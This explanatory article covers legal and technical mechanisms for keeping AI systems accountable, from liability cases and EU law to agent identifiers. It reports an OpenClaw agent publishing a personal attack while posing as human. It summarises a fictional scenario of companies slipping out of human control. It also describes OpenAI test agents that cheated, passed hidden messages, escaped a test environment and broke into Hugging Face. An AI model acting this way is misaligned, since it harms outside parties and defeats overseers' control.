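# Requiring AI systems to remain accountable to and accessible by humans: mechanisms and proposals

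## What the requirements ask for and why they are proposed

Legal and technical rules can require AI systems to remain accountable to people and accessible by them. These rules cover who is responsible for what an AI system does, who can reverse its decisions or stop it, and whether people can still use a service and reach a human being once software does the work. Some are already law, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, while others exist only as bills or as proposals in research papers. The questions they raise range from why software turned down someone's loan application to whether anyone could switch off a largely automated economy.

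In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that Earnest used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms, but failed to test them for unequal effects on different groups. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the office alleged was more likely to count against Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A "Knockout Rule" automatically rejected applications based on immigration status. Earnest also sent inaccurate denial notices, which kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. Because Earnest settled, these are all allegations, not court findings.

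### The three demands

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what an AI system did and bear the consequences. Massachusetts obtained much of this from Earnest: a payment, written policies on the use of AI, and regular compliance reports to the attorney general.

None of this gets a rejected applicant a loan unless someone can also change the outcome. An override is a human decision to reject, change or reverse a particular output of an AI system; an appeal is a request by the affected person that a human reconsider. Correcting one decision is sometimes not enough, because the rule behind it is at fault and will reject the next applicant too. Earnest agreed to drop both the Knockout Rule and the college default rate, which a lender can do by editing its own process. Software that acts continuously, and perhaps on other people's machines, is harder to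 halt. For that, someone must build in a shutdown capability in advance, which is the technical ability to stop a system running or to cut off access to it.

An appeal is also useless to an applicant who cannot find anyone to send it to. Human contact means that someone dealing with an automated service can reach a person who is able to act. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, an essay on why oversight falls behind automation, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that lets an institution process more cases but leaves the customer with less access to anyone authorised to fix the problem. A related requirement, continued access, means that people should be able to keep using an AI service on known terms, without losing it suddenly or arbitrarily. For example, a borrower who is mistakenly locked out of the automated service she uses to manage her repayments cannot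 pay, even though she has not been refused anything or lost an appeal.

These demands are worth distinguishing because a company can meet one and fail the others. It can pay every fine but never reopen a refused application, or run a call centre whose staff have no power to change anything. It can also install an off switch that works but arrange its contracts so that nobody is liable for what happened before someone pressed it.

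The word "accessible" is also ambiguous in this debate. It can describe records that a person can inspect and understand, a standard that Earnest's refusal notices allegedly failed to meet. It can describe a human whom the customer can reach. It can also describe an AI service that people are able to use at all, which is usually what governments mean by access to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for fair access to computing power and data. A widely available service may still give its users no understandable records and no human to contact.

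### Roles and terms

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The EU AI Act calls the developer the "provider". Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is wider than the everyday meaning of "developer" because it includes a body that has someone else develop the system and then sells it or gives it away under its own name. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can hold both roles. Earnest apparently did, since the attorney general objected both to how it trained its models and to how it used them. More often, a bank buys from a software firm that has built its product on a third company's model, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

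The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system in use and intervene. The affected person is whoever lives with the result, here the loan applicant, who may never have agreed to deal with a machine. A regulator is a public authority with power to enforce the rules. An independent verifier is an outside body that tests whether a company meets its safety or oversight duties, but it may have no power to punish anyone.

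An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running programs, with little step-by-step instruction. Agents make oversight difficult because, according to the Stanford Law School essay, institutions assign responsibility at points where somebody makes a decision, and an agent can combine several of those points into one continuous sequence. By the time a person sees the result, it may be too late to intervene. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so laws use computing power or cost as a stand-in.

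A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. This is a serious gap in the requirements, because the developer may be willing to answer for the model but have no way to stop any copy of it.

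### The production web

Accountability is harder to establish when no one in particular caused the harm than when an identifiable company, such as a lender, did. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could damage a whole society into six types based on accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed one group, and whether they meant it. The first type is "diffusion of responsibility", where no single institution is primarily responsible for the technology. A real example from the paper is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

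Their main illustration is a story, labeled as fiction, in which people cannot. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let the software direct their staff. Another company builds an engineering assistant whose abilities include upgrading the management assistant. For years, goods get cheaper, most people who lose their jobs leave with generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country. Firms that insist on keeping human workers cannot match their competitors' prices, so they fail or give in.

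Automated companies close deals faster, so they come to prefer one another as trading partners. They form a cluster, called the production web, that spans materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and factories that can build nearly anything. The cluster needs no input from outside companies. Its companies pursue some mix of profit, size, market share and status. Their software learned these goals by imitating human executives, and the goals are now encoded in large networks of parameters that people cannot read.

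Problems then emerge slowly. Officials in more cautious jurisdictions try to find out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but their audits reveal little because there are no paper trails that a human could easily follow. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the companies' aims are no longer aligned with human survival, the facilities are secure and everyone depends on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle. In the best outcome, people shut the companies down, which causes decades of hardship and possibly famine. In the worst, people and the automated companies go to war, or humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

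Critch and Russell reduce the story to a sequence of four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it really does help its users.
2. People hand over control bit by bit, because competition rewards institutions that (a) speed up their internal work through automation and (b) deal by preference with other fully automated companies.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow the process or shut it down.
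4. Once the loop of production and consumption closes, the companies need people neither as workers nor as customers. They have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and in time they do harm.

No step in this story requires anyone to be malicious, or even a malfunction that an inspector could find in one machine. Critch had made this point at greater length in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same end whichever party carries out each step, and he illustrates it by telling the story several ways. In one version, the companies abandon ordinary banks as too slow and trade in digital currencies, so the paper trail disappears. In another, the banks automate and keep up. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and why, but some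 countries relax the rules to attract business, and the stricter ones follow or decline. Both versions end the same way. Legible records are therefore not enough, even by the reasoning of the people most worried about losing them, because someone must also be able to act on what the records show.

Critch and Russell argue that the danger lies in how companies interact, and that there may be no single company that is responsible for it or even able to notice it, so auditing companies one at a time is not enough. They want algorithms to be regulated somewhat like food and drugs, and companies to file auditable reports on their use of computing power, as they already do for money and controlled substances. Above all, they want one or more institutions to oversee what they call "the algorithmic economy" and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. They leave open who should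 see the resulting global picture: the whole public, government agencies, an international non-governmental organisation or a professional standards body.

The story is persuasive as an argument, mainly because each step looks like something sensible managers would do. But it is not evidence, since it gives no probability and nobody has observed a production web. The step from the handover of control to the final harm is also weak. If each company's software faithfully served its shareholders, it should warn the board long before the oxygen ran short, because the shareholders need oxygen too. A defender could reply that the boards would themselves have waived those conversations one after another, to keep up with rivals that had already done so. That is possible, but the argument then depends on how strong the competitive pressure is, which cannot be measured from a story.

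Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI takes over the work, people lose some of this influence, and deliberate controls such as strikes and boycotts also weaken. They expect firms with strict human oversight to lose ground to those without it.

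Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. He says they include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down: political movements, conflict, and people changing their minds about the technology. He does not direct this objection at Critch and Russell, and it only partly applies to them. People in their story do notice and object, but the third step of the analysis is that these objections achieve nothing, which Critch and Russell assert more than they defend. Jedlička relies on historical analogies that he calls mainly heuristic, so neither side has shown how much resistance to expect. Rules on accountability and shutdown would presumably be one form of that resistance.

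### Reasons for and against

The everyday reason for the requirements is that AI systems make mistakes. They invent facts and write faulty code, and agents can do damage before anyone intervenes. Another reason is injustice, which the Earnest allegations suggest can come from a single variable in a model. Experts disagree about a third reason, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others dismiss the whole idea. In their own view, based on evidence published before December 2025, current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. A fourth reason is legitimacy, which matters even when the system is right. According to the Stanford Law School account, legitimacy depends on who can contest a decision, obtain an explanation and compel a correction, and an institution owes this to each person even if the decision cost little to produce.

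One objection to requiring human review is that each proper review takes a person's time and makes the applicant wait, while one more automated decision costs almost nothing. Review may also make the decision worse. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that humans made arbitrary assessments, and the National Law Review reports allegations that the company's override processes lacked appropriate oversight. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Human review may therefore give false reassurance when a person approves a decision without examining it. At the health insurer Cigna, for example, company physicians signed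 off on denials of claims in batches, reportedly spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

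## Deciding who answers for an AI system

A rule that someone must explain what an AI system did and pay for the damage has no effect until it specifies who. The candidates differ in what they can control, what they can pay and how liability would change their behaviour. Ideally, one party could both prevent the harm cheaply and afford to compensate for it. With AI, different parties often have the control and the money, and the party with the most control is sometimes hard to find.

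### The candidates

The developer makes the choices that affect every copy of a system, such as its training data, built-in safeguards and pre-release tests. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also change or withdraw the model later. Liability gives the developer a reason to fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which no customer can do alone. But the developer does not choose where the system is used, and a company that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a hospital has connected it to patient records. Some developers, such as OpenAI, can also pay a large settlement, while the volunteers behind a free program usually cannot.

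The deployer decides whether to use AI for a task, what the system may do without approval, and whether anyone checks the result. It is usually a business with an insurer, and the affected person already knows its name. Liability gives the deployer a reason to test what it buys and demand better terms from its suppliers, though it typically cannot inspect or repair the model inside the product.

*Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, shows how simple a case against a deployer can be. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued that it was not liable for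 information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada objected that the correct policy was on another page of its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but Moffatt won without having to explain how the chatbot worked or find out who had built it, which would have cost far more than the ticket.

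The user is whoever types the request or gives an agent a task. Someone asking a chatbot a question controls very little and can rarely pay for serious damage. Liability can discourage deliberate misuse, but it cannot make users repair a flaw they don't know about. Users of agents have more control. A person who gives an agent access to an email account and a credit card has made many of the choices a deployer makes, even though the EU AI Act does not count private users as deployers.

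A named individual inside a company can control a great deal or almost nothing, depending on rank. A chief executive can delay a release or pay for more monitoring. No executive could cover the losses from a large accident, but personal liability may still deter someone who would treat a corporate penalty as a business cost. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, along with five OpenAI entities, over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

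The remaining candidate is the AI system itself. An agent in one sense has the most direct control because it selects its own next step, but under present law it owns nothing that a court could take. A fine would also not improve its behaviour unless someone had designed it to respond to fines.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People ordinarily blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that neither of them has enough control to deserve the blame.

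This argument works better for blame than for compensation. Courts have long made employers pay for their employees' mistakes without requiring proof that the employer controlled the particular act. The argument is limited even for blame, because a company that releases a machine it knows to be unpredictable has made a decision that others can judge.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the worker nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude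 suddenly had to take over.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is less clear-cut, because the worker was at fault. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber, whose software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, and had done too little to keep its safety drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

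A company can comply with a rule that it must name an overseer and still create a "moral crumple zone", in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Naming an overseer helps only if the person has the authority, time and information to intervene, and if the company remains responsible too.

### Along the supply chain

Most AI products involve several companies. One supplies data, another a model, a third the cloud service that runs it, and a fourth sells the finished product. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the outcome often results from their combined work. Any of them may change its part without telling the others. Each can usually see its direct suppliers and customers but little further, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A few large providers also supply so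 many others that they can dictate contract terms, including who bears the risk. Under such terms, a bank with a faulty credit model may be liable for a component it cannot inspect.

Cobbe and her colleagues see this as a reason to regulate the chain as a whole. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability, meaning that no actor exists who could explain the conduct, submit to judgment and face the consequences. They think better auditing cannot help while the arrangement lasts, but changing the arrangement might.

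To build their framework, they searched a database in March 2026, then narrowed and supplemented the 472 results until they had 15 papers to analyse. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability, 13 with technical specialists, seven with legal specialists and seven with people who work on AI's social side. From this material they drew 20 conditions in nine categories. These include the spread of responsibility within and between organisations, opaque systems, and actors whom nobody can punish. In one condition, "nominal responsibility", a person is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene, which is close to a crumple zone.

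Twenty interview passages described practitioners who were unaware of, or had no contact with, the accountability standards meant for them, while no passage in the 15 papers did. Companies that present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern came up in 27 passages from the papers and four from the interviews. These figures count passages and cannot show how common a problem is.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the framework on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. Their main evidence is an incident involving matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and social media account and passed as a human. Nobody could identify its operator for more than a week, so only the agent was visible. OpenClaw's licence disclaims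 liability throughout the chain of parties involved.

The incident shows how easily an operator can hide, but it does not establish that accountability was impossible, because the operator existed throughout and could have prevented the attack. The test also relied on three public sources, and a single researcher coded all the interviews, although the team discussed disagreements. One interviewee, a computer science professor, gave a good reply to the paper's strongest claim by pointing out that someone bitten by a dog sues the owner. By the same reasoning, an agent's inability to bear punishment matters only if nobody else can answer for it.

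### Fault, strict liability and AB 316

Under fault liability, usually called negligence in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. In a product case, the claimant must show that the manufacturer's product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

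Fault rules and strict liability create different incentives. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but a test run still has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage to outsiders, for an expected damage of $10,000. If the run is worth $8,000 to the developer, the developer will go ahead under a fault rule, because it was careful and would owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $10,000 and would cancel the run. But a developer with only $200,000 to lose would expect to pay 1% of that, or $2,000, so it would go ahead under either rule. Strict liability therefore deters poorly when the defendant cannot pay the full damages, unless the law also requires insurance.

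Claimants in the United States often plead both strict product liability and negligence. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under each theory. Pleading both is partly a precaution, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail in California for this reason alone.

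AB 316 does not create strict liability or decide which company in a chain should pay. Defendants can still dispute causation, blame another party or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. This last defense leaves part of the responsibility gap in place, because a developer who cannot blame the AI can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected it to act as it did.

### The two European directives

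The EU has chosen strict liability for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is the main defendant. Others who can be liable are the maker of a defective component, a company that substantially modifies a product, and an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. When several are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and contracts between the companies cannot remove that right.

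The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, which is difficult when even the developer struggles to explain the system. Courts can therefore order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the defendant must then rebut it. Manufacturers can normally still defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which could matter a great deal when an AI system behaves in a new way.

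Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Financial loss or discrimination alone does not qualify. Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover the fare, nor could a loan applicant use it to claim compensation for being rejected by a biased credit model.

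The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these other claims. It kept national fault rules but would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In certain cases, once the claimant had proved fault, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. Claimants outside the product rules must now rely on existing national law, which differs between member states.

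### California's case against OpenAI

In most of the cases above, it is hard to identify the right defendant. It is much easier in the suit California filed on 16 November 2026, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their tasks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but not Altman. It centres on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

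One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it need not show that any customer relied on them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while deliberately removing safeguards from the models it was testing. It also alleges that for weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

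IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also objects to the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It may be harder to hold the company responsible for this. California's computer-crime statute, for example, applies to people who access a system knowingly and without permission. If the state relied on it, the court would have to decide whose knowledge counts when no employee chose the target.

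The other claim is public nuisance, which requires the state to show that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares, and that the harm outweighs the conduct's social value. California argues that unsafe testing has little value compared with the danger to anyone who uses a connected computer. But the suit's concerns about power grids, hospitals and banks are about possible attacks, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), while the known intrusions hit particular organisations. The court will have to decide whether a risk to everyone is enough to establish a public nuisance.

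Foreseeability is likely to be the main dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The California Attorney General replies that it was "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. They would still make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the later incidents were a surprise, though their value as evidence about the July attack depends on how many came before it.

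OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could weaken OpenAI's defence, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has withheld details of the other incidents. If true, the company would have failed in its duty to explain as well as its duty to pay. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

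### Legal personhood for agents without owners

Someone harmed by an OpenAI system at least has a company to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Its code may come from open-source contributors around the world, none of whom is plausibly responsible for the harm. A court looking for a responsible person would not find one, and the victim would get nothing even if the agent had money.

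They propose letting the victim sue the agent itself. Maritime law already does something similar with ships, which can cause immense damage while their owners hide abroad behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if no owner appears to defend it and pay the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. This gives a hidden owner a strong reason to appear. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or order its software halted.

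A ship can be sued without anyone believing it is conscious, and Leibo and colleagues think the same could be true of AI. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons and can split up. A company, for example, can own property but cannot vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognise and protect its relationship with Māori communities. An AI agent might receive only the responsibilities needed for a lawsuit, together with what they call an address, a stable identity through which others can find it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. On this view, victims could have a defendant before anyone settles what AI "really is".

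The main objection to AI personhood is that companies would use it to avoid liability. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), after the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. A company could assign a risky activity to an AI agent with almost no money, keep the profits, and leave victims to sue the agent. Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries in this way, and courts only occasionally make the parent company pay. AI personhood could give companies a cheaper way to do this, and would revive the argument that failed for Air Canada.

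Leibo and colleagues can reply that their proposal is aimed particularly at agents whose owners are absent or unidentifiable. A statute could keep any human owner liable along with the agent, and could require the agent to hold insurance. These conditions would answer much of the objection, but they would also give owners a new reason to become untraceable, since an owner nobody can find would lose only what the agent holds. The comparison with ships is weaker here too, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas software can move its funds and leave copies on other machines.

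In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI and to some natural features, such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also deny AI personhood, and would bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

These laws keep companies from passing their liability to a machine, but they don't help the victim of an agent with no known owner. A legislature might help such victims, without making agents legal persons, by allowing claims against an agent's funds. American courts can already hear forfeiture cases against cash or a car without treating either as a person. How often anyone would need such a claim depends on how many agents have no owner at all. The agent in the matplotlib incident had an operator whose identity was hidden, and an identifier linking each agent to a person or company would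 make it harder for operators to hide.

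## Keeping records that trace an action to a person

An identifier can show who is behind an agent, but to understand what went wrong, an outsider also needs to know who authorised the action, what the system did, and what the overseer saw and decided.

### Following a wrong order back to a person

Suppose a dental practice uses an AI agent to buy supplies. It wants 50 boxes of gloves, but 50 cases arrive, each holding ten boxes, with a bill for $4,000 instead of $400. Someone trying to find out why would work backwards from the delivery:

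1. The supplier has the order, the time it arrived and an identifier for the agent that placed it. The identifier leads to the software company that runs the agent, and to the practice's account there.
2. The software company's log shows which version of the model was running and each step it took. The agent read a stock list on which a receptionist had typed "gloves, 50", opened the supplier's website and chose cases.
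3. The account settings show that the practice's owner let the agent spend up to $1,000 alone and named the office manager to approve anything larger. The agent therefore asked her.
4. A saved copy of the approval screen shows the words "Monthly glove restock" and two buttons, with no quantity or price.
5. The log shows that the manager pressed "approve" four seconds later, under her own login.

Someone who saw only the last entry in the log would think the manager was careless. The saved screen shows that she had no way to spot the mistake, so the company that designed the screen and the owner who relied on it face harder questions than she does. Without the saved screen, she could become a "moral crumple zone", meaning that she would take the blame for a failure she had little control over.

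Ordinary gaps in the records can break the trail. If the staff share a login, the last entry can't be traced to one person. If the supplier and the software company don't use the same order number, they have to match their records by time, which is guesswork on a busy day. The agent's explanation of why it chose cases is also weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

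### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that they automatically record events throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring, for hiring, and in some regulated products. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the developer and deployer monitor it.

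The Act requires logs of remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For most systems, the Act does not list the events to record. It has no equivalent requirement, for example, to log who checked a credit-scoring system's refusal.

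Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require developers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months may be too short for someone who discovers only later that a decision was part of a pattern. By comparison, the new Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

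A national authority can demand the logs from the developer with a reasoned request, and must keep confidential information secret. The Act gives the affected person no general right to read the logs. A rejected borrower may be able to get an explanation of the decision, a copy of her personal data under data protection law, or a court order for disclosure if she sues, but each of these may omit relevant log entries.

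The EU has postponed these logging duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they will not cover an agent that buys gloves, because that is not a high-risk use. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system's release, which is when some of the most capable agents run with the fewest safeguards.

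### What an agent's identifier would contain

Researchers have proposed identifiers that would work for any agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests a unique identifier that links an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer, with further information on an attached "agent card". *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by proposing an ID for each "instance" of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. The IDs are assigned at this level because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one.

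A proposed AI ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. It would combine a unique string with information about the AI instance, or links to it. This could include past incidents, safety test results, the instructions the instance is running under, and any instances that it created or that created it. If someone told an agent to run an influence campaign and it started hundreds of copies, investigators could follow each copy's ID back to the original.

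The company that runs the system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could issue the ID. A website would receive it with the agent's request and would need to check three things:

- that nobody altered the ID on the way, which ordinary encrypted connections can ensure;
- that it came from the claimed issuer, which the issuer can prove with a digital signature;
- that it belongs to this agent, and that nobody copied it from another one. Chan and colleagues suggest adapting existing standards that attach a record of origin to a piece of content.

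An ID that passes all three checks is only as reliable as its issuer, because a signature proves who made a claim about an agent, not that the claim is true.

A genuine ID may also fail to name anyone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions. Number plates work similarly, since everyone can see the plate but the owner's name is in a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the names behind agents and release them only for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. Banks already verify their customers' identities, so an agent that uses a bank account is fairly easy to trace, but many other services have only a username.

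### Privacy, forgery and unregistered agents

A complete record of what an agent did for its user includes the user's purchases, searches and messages. An intermediary would hide users' names from every website the agent visits, but its own database would become an obvious target for thieves and governments. Chan and his co-authors warn in the 2024 paper that whoever receives a user's identity can pass it on, deliberately or not.

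Forgery is hard to rule out because an identifier has to accompany the agent's output. People can remove attached data, and can sometimes remove a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the output itself.

Unregistered agents are a bigger problem. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no company to issue an ID, and someone planning fraud will not request one. Services could refuse agents without IDs, but the 2024 paper recommends against this. It suggests limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people. In these trials, services might limit how many requests an agent without an ID can make. That seems sensible while few agents have IDs, but the operators who are hardest to trace would face little more than slower service.

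Identifiers are also of little use until many services recognise them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that these schemes were still in early development and too new to tell whether they would work at scale.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct NIST to write standards for finding and controlling agents. According to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026), an organisation following the standards would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them,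 and be able to revoke their access at any time.

A bill in Congress would set standards for AI agents that include tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Gottheimer's office says that federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

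NIST would also have to decide who can vouch for an agent's identity. Infoblox, one of the bill's supporters, wants standards built on the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Infoblox sells services for managing that system and GoDaddy, another supporter, sells domain names, so both have a commercial interest in this design. The AI AGENT Act, described in a draft summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), would instead have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents.

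An inventory of AI agents would help a company that does not know which ones its employees have installed. It would help less against an outside attack, because the victim cannot list agents that belong to someone else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and looking for ways to cheat. Some of the agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

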